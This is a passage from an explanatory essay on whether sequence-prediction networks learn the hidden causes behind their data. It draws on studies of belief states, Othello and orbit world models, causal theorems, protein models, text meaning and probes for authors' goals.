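The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next symbol is even to someone who knows p. No network can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the network's predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every symbol. In the earlier example of two charged positions, the entropy was 0.47 bits, and the network that ignored position 30 had a divergence of 0.53 bits.

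The prediction objective determines the best output in every context that occurs in the data, but not how the network computes it. An enormous table of contexts and probabilities has the same loss as a faithful simulation of the process if both give the same predictions in those contexts. In contexts that never occur in the data, their predictions can differ without affecting the loss.

A hidden variable z affects the best prediction only through this sum:

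p(x | past) = Σ p(z | past) p(x | z, past)

If the probabilities of later symbols don't depend on a variable z, representing z doesn't improve the network's predictions, so training doesn't favor it.

### A source that the predictor never sees

Suppose that a machine has two sources. The first emits "1" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and otherwise they emit "0". A fair coin decides at the start which source produces the whole sequence. A predictor that sees only the symbols should begin by giving "1" a probability of 0.55. If the first two symbols are both 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they came from the first source:

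(0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.405 / 0.425 = 0.953

The next symbol is then 1 with probability 0.953 × 0.9 + 0.047 × 0.2 = 0.867. An ideal predictor behaves as if it had inferred the source. In this example, the prediction always equals 0.2 plus 0.7 times the probability of the first source, so anyone who sees the output 0.867 can calculate the 0.953. The network must therefore contain that information.

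The network could still reach 0.867 by counting 1s and 0s and putting the counts into a formula, with nothing inside it that corresponds to two sources. The data don't even establish that there are two sources, because a machine with no hidden source could produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. It would count its own past outputs and emit "1" with probability 0.55 at first, 0.867 after two 1s, and so on. Weinstein and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity between fitness and shared ancestry.

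### Two causal stories for one table

Causal direction is a harder problem for a predictor. Suppose that X records whether one gene is active in a cell and Y whether another is. Each is active in half of all cells, and they agree in 80% of them:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X may cause Y, with X active in half of the cells and Y taking the same state as X with probability 0.8. Or Y may cause X in the same way. Both explanations produce exactly this table, so both have an expected loss of 1.72 bits per cell, and collecting more cells won't show which is right. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either, because each needs three numbers.

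The two explanations imply different results when a biologist switches X on from outside. Y is then active with probability 0.8 if X causes Y, but stays at 0.5 if Y causes X, because the switch has no effect on Y. A network can therefore predict undisturbed cells perfectly and still be wrong about the switched ones.

### Belief states in small transformers

An ideal predictor has to track whatever affects later symbols, but a trained network is not ideal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested how close small transformers come to this ideal. They looked for a precise version of Sutskever's remark about the underlying reality behind a token.

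Their data came from hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between a few internal states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a probability for each state. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state. If η is the belief before symbol x arrives, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, then the updated belief is

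η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The denominator is the sum of the entries in ηT⁽ˣ⁾, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The machine with two sources is a simple case in which the state never changes.

One of the processes that Shai and colleagues studied has three states and three symbols. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points that an ideal observer visits form a fractal. They trained a transformer on the symbols alone and fitted a linear regression from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, every point collapsed to the middle of the triangle, which suggests that fitting a regression to the fractal is not enough to reproduce it.

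They also found that networks represent more than the next prediction requires. Another of their processes emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins midway and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees 1 followed by 0 can't tell whether the next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give the next symbol a 0.5 probability of being 1. But the first observer knows that the symbol after that is 0, while the second should give it a 0.75 probability of being 1. A network that kept only its next prediction would discard information that it needs one step later.

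One process tested had 36 belief states, many of which shared the same next prediction. Distances between the network's internal representations followed distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and differences between next predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The information was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it.

These networks recover hidden variables, at least when there are three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks carry out the Bayesian update. They also note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, and they expect a network to represent the smallest of them. If the mechanism that actually generates the data is larger or differently arranged, training on prediction does not favor recovering it. A network can also reach low loss without representing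 the beliefs linearly. Rick Goldstein showed this by setting a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the 36-state process perfectly without such a representation.

### The Othello board

Othello is closer to a world with rules. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

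On new games, the trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues showed that memory doesn't explain this by training another copy without any game that began with one particular opening. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activations. A small nonlinear probe classified each square as empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same probe on an untrained network. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%. The follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that a linear probe works if the discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by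 colour.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe indicated that one square had changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On boards that legal play cannot reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore applies something like the rules of Othello to an internal board, even when that board could not have appeared in training.

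*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes "world model" in this literature to mean a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure, and the Othello network comes close to having one. But the board is an easy hidden variable to recover, because the moves so far determine it completely and it determines which moves can follow.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the positions of the planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses and falls with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's force law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions on new solar systems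 had an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues then applied a test that they call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way when a small amount of data would allow many. A network that has organised orbits by their masses, positions and velocities should easily learn any new quantity that depends on these. The test works as follows:

1. Choose the state that the proposed world model assigns to each sequence. For orbits, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
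2. Invent a function of the state and use it to label a small set of sequences.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these labels, which means continuing its training and letting its weights change.
4. Record the copy's outputs on other sequences.
5. Start again with a new function. For orbits, they used 100.
6. For each pair of sequences, measure how well the output for one predicts the output for the other across all the functions.
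7. Compare the results with those of a learner that receives the true state.

A network that generalises by state should give similar outputs for sequences in similar states, whichever function it has just learned. The orbit network often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for very different ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity directly, then used a search program to find a formula that matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and it doesn't include the distance between the bodies. The same search recovered Newton's law when they used it on a model that received the true state.

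Vafa and colleagues got a similar result for Othello. They fine-tuned transformers on small tasks, having first trained some of them to predict moves. These pretrained transformers were no better than the others at treating two games alike when their boards matched (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect), and they were worse at distinguishing different boards (0.624 against 0.843). When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves. The researchers suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to find the legal next moves.

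An ideal predictor would need to track more than the current legal moves, because two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different ones later. The inductive-bias probe's result is still compatible with the earlier Othello experiments. An error of 1.7% per square is already about one wrong square per board. Li and colleagues also measured what the network uses for the task it was trained on, whereas the inductive-bias probe measures how it generalises when it learns a new task.

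### The dispute over the orbit network

Fine-tuning alters the network, so it may destroy what researchers want to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network and fitted only a linear probe for force. On 50 sets of orbits with unfamiliar settings, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's computation accounted for much of the frozen probe's accuracy.

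They blame the data that Vafa and colleagues used for fine-tuning, in which the star always had the same mass. Fine-tuning on these uniform examples weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from prediction than it did. In a supernova simulation, the networks predicted poorly and the frozen probe found almost nothing, yet full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71 because it taught the network the answer.

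The orbit network evidently contained information about force that the original test missed, but it may not have contained Newton's law of gravitation. Force is proportional to acceleration, which over short intervals is roughly proportional to the next position, minus twice the present one, plus the previous one. Any network that predicts the next position accurately therefore has most of what a probe for force needs, even if it predicts by continuing a curve. Internò and colleagues' derivation supports this, since it links low prediction error to success with a linear probe. The formula they extracted does contain the inverse square of the distance, but it adds this to a leftover function of distance and mass, while in Newton's law the masses multiply.

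*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant ones, and the trained network had only roughly recovered the bins' order. An inverse-square law is hard to compute without an accurate measure of distance.

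Liu and colleagues therefore used the coordinates themselves, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and probed it for force and for the measurements of the ellipse:

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's equations can predict a planet's next position from its last two, and a network given only those two learned to encode the force almost perfectly. A network given 100 positions instead encoded the ellipse of the orbit, as in Kepler's laws. It also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

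This is the clearest counterexample here to the idea that better prediction brings a network closer to the cause. The ellipse is more than a superficial correlation, because it compactly and accurately describes something that never appears in the data. But it doesn't help predict what would happen if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would predict such cases better.

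Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained orbit networks to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as to predict the next symbol. The networks' long forecasts improved, even though the part that reports angular momentum isn't used in forecasting. Prediction training alone on their 100,000 orbits had evidently not taught the networks something useful. But they also found that a better readout of a physical quantity doesn't necessarily bring better long forecasts, which is another reason for caution about probes.

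In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) treat the orbit network as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers cannot count on extracting mechanisms from a finished predictor, and should design training to favour learning them. The effect of shortening the network's history supports that advice. The frozen-probe result makes it harder to defend their claim that the original networks consistently failed to internalise Newtonian mechanics.

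### Theorems about adaptable agents

Some mathematical results seem to give a stronger guarantee. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned what causes what in that environment. An agent here is anything that turns observations into a decision, and a prediction counts as a decision.

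The assumptions are demanding. Someone may intervene on any variable in the environment, for instance by fixing its value, or choose at random between such interventions. The agent receives a description of the change and must then do nearly as well as possible without retraining. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine its success, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. If all this holds, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone, except in finely tuned cases. The error shrinks as the agent gets closer to optimal.

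This works for the two genes because, if a predictor reliably gives the right probability for Y after someone switches X on, its predictions show which gene affects the other.

A network trained only on undisturbed cells has no reliable way to meet the theorem's conditions, because its data do not determine which answer is right. Richens and Everitt make the same point about a learner that knows only how often X and Y occur together. To adapt to the changes the theorem covers, the learner would have to solve a causal discovery problem, which is impossible from those frequencies without further assumptions.

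Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue goals over several steps. They assume that the agent observes the environment fully, that the environment has finitely many states and unchanging rules, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent must handle any combination of goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering it pairs of alternative goals and watching which one it pursues, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

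√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the limit is 0.71 for goals of two steps, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.1 for goals of 51 steps. They also proved that if an agent cares only about the very next state, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and weakened the requirement of generality.

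These results do not apply directly to a passive predictor, which chooses no actions and pursues no goals. If its data recorded every state and action, it would gain this kind of world model by predicting well, because the model consists of the probabilities of the next state. But the dispute about sequence models is over causes missing from the data, and the 2025 theorem assumes that nothing is missing. Even under that assumption, Richens and colleagues point out, an agent could succeed at every goal without information about whether X causes Y or Y causes X when the two change together. Their theorem shows only that a world model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

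### Experiments in the data, and causes out of reach

A network trained only on existing records can still learn from experiments described in them. Suppose that one record in a hundred comes from a cell in which a biologist switched X on or off, and that the record mentions this. If X causes Y, a network that assumes that Y causes X will give Y a 0.5 probability of matching X in these cases, when the true probability is 0.8. Its loss will be 0.28 bits higher per experiment, or just under 0.003 bits averaged over all records. The difference is tiny, but the two explanations no longer predict the data equally well, so with enough data, training can favour the right one.

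Data about experiments can also teach a model how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents trained only to imitate experts. When these agents could intervene at test time, they worked out and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models trained only to predict the next word did something similar when prompted with a few examples of experiments, including explanations and reasoning. A lack of interventions in the training data therefore limits a model more than passive learning does.

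Other causes are present in the data but take too much computation to recover. Yudkowsky's page of hashes is one example. Another comes from encryption software, where a generator can stretch a secret 128-bit key into a stream of a million bits that looks like coin tosses. The key determines the whole stream, so the stream's entropy is at most 128 bits. But if the generator is secure, no feasible computation predicts the stream much better than chance, and a real network's loss stays at about 1 bit per symbol, or a million bits in total. Training will not find the key, even though recovering it would remove nearly all of that loss.

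The physics of protein folding may be a milder case. Simulating the forces on every atom takes an enormous amount of computation, while recognising a familiar motif takes little and usually gives the right contact.

### What favours recovering a cause

Varied data help because a cause that never varies has no effect on the relative probabilities of later symbols. If every star in the training data has the same mass, a network can predict every orbit without representing mass. Once the masses differ, a network that doesn't represent them has a higher loss. But variation is not enough if the cause always varies together with something else, as with the two genes.

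A predictor is also more likely to recover a cause that affects many symbols. Suppose a hidden switch influences 20 binary symbols that are otherwise independent. Listing the correlation of every pair takes 190 numbers. Describing the switch and its effects takes 41, with one for how often the switch is on and two for each symbol, giving the probability that the symbol is 1 when the switch is on and when it is off. The Othello board also allows a shorter description, because the same 64 squares determine which moves are legal in every game.

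A network needs that saving only if its capacity is limited. If it had room to store every training sequence, it could reach a low training loss without finding the switch, and Hou and colleagues suspect that large protein models do store some proteins. But limited capacity favours compact descriptions, and the most compact one need not be causal, just as Kepler's ellipse describes a planet's orbit compactly without describing the gravity that causes it.

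Changed conditions can distinguish between descriptions that fit ordinary data equally well, as the records of experiments did for the two genes. If the training data include no such changes, researchers can still use them to test a model. Li and colleagues did this with boards that no legal game could reach, and the spliced proteins were the same kind of test.

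## Where does the comparison between proteins and text fail?

A transformer can learn to predict proteins or essays, and the mathematics of log loss is the same for both. But an essay has an author, who had reasons for writing it and may have stated them. Some differences between proteins and text make hidden causes easier to recover from text, while others make them harder to recover.

### Hidden letters and next words

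Most of the networks in which researchers have found contacts fill in hidden amino acids, whereas GPT models predict the next token. In the example of the two charges, a masked network that connects positions 30 and 85 saves 0.53 bits whenever one is hidden and the other is visible. A next-symbol network also benefits from the connection, but it can save those bits only at position 85, because it predicts position 30 before it has read position 85.

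Next-word prediction may be better than masked prediction for learning an author's purpose. A masked network can often fill a gap using the words immediately around it. A next-word network sees only the preceding words, so a good guess about where the author is heading improves its predictions more. The Othello network learned the board by predicting the next symbol. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes networks of both kinds that learned to work out the values of expressions in an artificial logic language after training only on those expressions. The change of objective is therefore a weak reason to doubt the comparison, although it is still unclear why Thorstenson could not read contacts out of two next-symbol protein networks.

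### Twenty letters or thousands of words

Protein networks use an alphabet of slightly more than 20 symbols, and an average protein is about 300 amino acids long. Meta's early Llama text models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and a document can run to many thousands of tokens. A single word such as "unfortunately" narrows down what an author is doing, while the letter K in a protein sequence means little without the letters around it.

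Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, looked for signs of this difference inside networks. They took four designs, each with one version trained on text and another on proteins, and split the attention scores into parts:

w ≈ a(i − j) + b(kⱼ) + c(qᵢ)

The first part depends only on the distance between positions i and j. The second depends on the symbol at position j and its context, and the third on the symbol at position i. Dividing the variance of the first part by that of the second shows how much an attention head relies on position compared with content. Hart and colleagues calculated this ratio for 1,000 proteins and 1,000 pieces of text, then measured how much it varied from one input to another:

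| Design | Trained on text | Trained on proteins |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.493 | 1.262 |
| ALBERT | 0.288 | 0.752 |
| T5 (encoder) | 0.440 | 0.878 |
| XLNet | 0.828 | 0.451 |

In three of the four designs, the protein version changed its balance more between inputs, layers and heads. The exception was XLNet, probably because it learns by predicting symbols in shuffled order. Hart and colleagues suggest that a network with so few symbols needs more flexible attention, but they could not test this because nobody can give proteins a larger alphabet. Their result is a reason not to assume that a text network organises what it has learned as a protein network does, but it doesn't measure how much either has learned about causes.

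They also trained a small classifier on each layer of ESM-2 and stopped the computation once a classifier was confident enough. This identified enzyme types 2.85 points better than the last layer did, while using about an eighth fewer layers. An earlier study of text networks found that stopping early saves computation but reduces accuracy. As with ESMC, ESM-2's last layers may specialise in predicting amino acids. The answer to a question about a text is usually more text, so a text network's final predictions may be closer to what people want to know. The comparison doesn't cover GPT models, because all the networks in it were encoders, which represent a sequence without generating one.

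### One fold, many proteins; one goal, one document

A protein family contains many sequences that evolved under the constraints of one fold, but a particular author's goal may have shaped only one document. ESM-2 does much worse on proteins with few known relatives, so the lack of related documents looks like a serious problem for learning an author's goal from text.

The problem is less serious if the goal is common. Suppose half of all product reviews are sincere and half are paid for, and each word provides on average 0.02 bits of evidence about which kind a review is. A 500-word review then provides 10 bits, which typically means odds of about 1,000 to 1. One document can be enough to identify the goal, provided the network has already learned from other documents how paid reviewers write. Millions of authors have tried to sell something or complain about something, so these aims have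 large "families". A plan that only one person ever had has no such family, and a network could represent it only by combining more familiar aims.

### Writers conceal and explain

Writers choose their words with readers in mind, and sometimes to mislead them, whereas natural selection has no intentions. A writer's purpose can help a predictor because it connects distant parts of a document. But if the writer conceals an aim perfectly, representing that aim doesn't help a network predict the text. For example, if paid reviewers write exactly what sincere customers would have written, knowing about the payment doesn't improve predictions of their words.

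On the other hand, people often describe the causes of what they write. Letters begin "I am writing to complain", and textbooks state that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, whereas a protein sequence doesn't include a note that positions 30 and 85 touch. A text network can learn Newton's law by predicting sentences about it, but the orbit networks had to infer it from positions. A reliable sentence such as "X activates Y" also shows which gene controls the other, which no amount of data on undisturbed cells could show.

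Text is therefore a richer source of knowledge about causes than protein sequences are, which weakens the analogy. When a text model correctly explains why someone wrote a letter, it may be drawing on novels and advice columns in which people discuss such motives. The protein results are evidence that networks can infer a cause from its traces, but a text model may have learned the cause from explicit descriptions instead.

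It is also much harder to check what a text model has inferred about an author. Rao and colleagues could check ESM-1b's contacts against structures that laboratories had measured, mostly by methods such as X-ray crystallography. No instrument measures an author's goal, so researchers can ask the author, who may lie or not know, or ask other readers, who see only the same text as the network and may misread it in the same way. They can check more reliably by assigning goals to writers in an experiment, or by studying records such as chess games, where the rules define what counts as winning.

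### Can a network learn meaning from form?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a network trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, such as getting someone to open a window. The training data contain the expressions but not the intents, so in their view a network cannot learn the relation.

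In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are and can only offer the kind of praise that B used to send. When A asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, it has nothing useful to suggest.

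When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models produce sensible advice, but they were trained on many descriptions of bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a learner that has found general patterns doesn't need to memorise each reply.

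ESM-2 is in much the same position as the octopus. It has only received letters, yet its activations encode which parts of a molecule touch. Bender and Koller could answer that these activations are only numbers until someone fits a regression to a measured structure, or already knows that positions that strongly affect each other tend to be in contact. That is true, and it suggests that a network can learn how hidden things are related, which is all that many predictions require, without any information about what those things are.

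They also proposed a version with code, in which a network trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any of their inputs or outputs, and must then execute a program. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. Programmers often write assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value, most of which are true. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can check whether any two expressions are equal in any given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can take an expression and go through all strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to it. It then uses that string's place in the order as the expression's meaning, so two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

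This method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a set of languages in which a program checks whether a number n is smaller than a secret number M, which may be infinite. A learner that has tried every n up to 1,000 and always got "true" can't tell whether M is 1,001 or infinite, and the same problem arises after any finite number of questions. But the proof depends on n having no upper limit. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough. Merrill and colleagues expected natural language to be harder than code, but their proof doesn't cover it. The networks in the 2022 study of logic expressions did substantially worse when the values depended on context.

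Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, gave a more optimistic answer, in which writers' goals are what put meaning into the text. In their simplest case, speakers pick at random from the sentences that they believe. After saying "John has two cats", a speaker is then exactly as likely to say "John has a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, since anyone who believes the first also believes the second. "John has a dog" is less likely, because only some of these speakers believe it. In general, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

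p(xy) = p(xx)

where xy means x followed by y. Someone with a perfect predictor could therefore work out what follows from what using only its probabilities. The researchers proved a similar result for speakers who try to be both informative and brief. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for sentences of four words, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words. A real network would have to generalise from similar sentences instead.

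Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test for informative speakers on real networks, including Llama 2. The networks' probabilities did help to identify entailment, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Informative speakers should hardly ever state something that follows from what they have just said, yet the networks gave such sentences higher probabilities than others. This matches how people write, since they repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples of books, news and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them, whereas the theory allows for at most a few in 100,000.

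The networks had evidently learned a habit of writers that the theory left out. Anyone who relied on the theory to interpret the networks would have got the result backwards. The researchers noticed the problem because people had labelled pairs of sentences for entailment, but a mistaken theory about writers' goals would be harder to catch.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, came close to running the Java experiment. They trained a transformer to predict the next token in small programs for moving around a grid. In the training data, each program came after several examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The states in between never appeared in the data, but a probe could read them from the network's activations, and it became more accurate as training went on. Bender and Koller had excluded inputs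 and outputs from their version, so strictly speaking this doesn't refute them. But they had also said a learner could use such examples only if its developers equipped it to recognise them, and Jin and Rinard's network used them without being equipped to do so.

Other replies reject the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi (2022) argues that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, so researchers have to examine a network's internal states to find out whether it has meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen, as described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that uses his name, and that language models may inherit reference in the same way. About half of the language processing researchers in a 2022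 survey agreed that a network trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system. In their view, a model can capture real patterns in language, including what people would say in other circumstances, without representing the mechanisms that produce it, much as the orbit network with a long history captured patterns in planetary motion without representing the mechanisms behind them.

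### Can a predictor know more than its authors?

Protein sequences carry information that no human supplied, as ReaderM argued. The closest equivalent in human text is a record of things the writer doesn't understand. For example, someone who keeps a weather log copies numbers from a barometer, and the patterns in a century of such logs don't depend on what the writers knew about weather. But in most text, the author's understanding determines what goes into it.

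A predictor can also outperform the people who produced its training data by combining their work. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on online chess games by players rated below a set limit. The networks received the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or the players' ratings. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the networks reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the available points.

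The networks managed this only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a network favour its most probable outputs. At temperature τ, it chooses move y with probability

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the network uses the probabilities it has learned, which are an average over the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that such an average can't do better than the best player, assuming that each player is equally likely to have made each move. Lower temperatures can turn the average into a majority vote. In this invented example, three players find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise make their own favourite mistake:

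| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Average | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Mistake A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mistake B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mistake C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |

If all three players favoured mistake A, it would have an average probability of 0.6, and a network at a temperature near zero would always make that mistake. The method therefore needs players who make different mistakes. This may be why the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. In common positions, the moves in its training data varied less than those in the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

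Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data, so a literal vote is rarely possible. The networks must have treated similar positions alike, and a text network has to do the same with a goal that appears in only one document. Zhang and colleagues stress that they showed only that networks can remove errors, and found no evidence that a network can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

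Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a network can outperform the authors it learns from, using invented facts about fictional people and places. When 100 simulated authors each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a network trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. If authors shared misconceptions, a majority vote would give wrong answers, but a network can still do well if authors write mostly about what they know. With enough such authors, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

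In the hardest test, the questions required combining facts from different authors, and no author knew the answer. For example, one author might know who someone's teacher was, another might know where that teacher was born, and the question would be where the person's teacher was born. A network with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common place. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues note that their account does not cover the discovery of skills that no author has.

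Both studies judge all the authors by a single standard, winning at chess in one and getting facts right in the other. Nearly all chess players want to win, so their most common move is a kind of vote on how to do that. People who write about a proposed dam want different things, so their most common opinion isn't necessarily a better guide to getting what any one of them wants. A network has to distinguish one aim from the others before it can combine what many authors know about pursuing it.

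## Do text models represent the goals of the people who wrote the text?

Suppose a manager finds an employee called Sam impossible to work with, so she praises him warmly in a reference to get another company to hire him. A network that predicts her letter could represent its topic and style, which are those of a formal job reference. It could represent a lasting trait of the manager, such as her age, or one of her beliefs, such as that the other company takes praise at face value. It could also represent her goal, which is to get rid of Sam.

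In ordinary text these four things tend to be correlated, so a probe meant for one may detect another. Researchers can separate them by changing one and keeping the others fixed. For example, rewording the letter changes its style but not its goal. The manager's age is the same in everything she writes that week, even if her goal differs from message to message. Her beliefs change when she learns something new.

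Goals are the hardest to isolate because they affect words only in combination with beliefs. If the manager learns that the other company distrusts lavish praise, she will write a more measured letter, with the same goal that would otherwise have led her to write a glowing one. Suppose researchers find a direction in a network's activations that seems to represent her goal. Strengthening it should produce more praise if the company trusts praise, and less if it doesn't. If strengthening it produces more praise in both cases, the direction represents praise rather than her goal.

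The work on proteins and board games suggests three further checks. A representation of a goal should persist when the wording changes, much as ESM-2 still predicted many of the same contacts after similar amino acids replaced the original ones. Editing that representation should change the output the way a different goal would, just as editing the Othello network's representation of the board changed which moves it predicted. And because ESM-2 does worse on proteins with few known relatives, researchers should also test a goal probe on writers unlike those they used to fit it.

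### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, made a careful case that text models represent something about authors' goals. He starts from a framework that philosophers use to explain action. A person has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. Together these produce an intention I, in this case to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance U. Andreas treats a collection of text as the result of random draws at each stage:

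(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I)

The training data contain only text, but a writer's beliefs and desires constrain the whole document, so a network can predict the rest of it better by inferring them from the beginning. Andreas claims that current models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text. He also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say. He does not claim that the models are human-like in general, and he calls the framework a simplification because some text has no communicative purpose and some is generated automatically.

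The framework also shows why a goal is hard to infer. Someone who tells you to take an umbrella may believe it will rain and want you to stay dry, or may believe it will be sunny and want you to look silly. Both combinations of belief and goal produce the same sentence, so distinguishing them improves a model's predictions only if they lead to different text elsewhere.

To illustrate his claims, Andreas simulated an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 articles consists of ten statements that its author believes. He trained a small recurrent network on the articles without author labels. A linear probe identified the type of author from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

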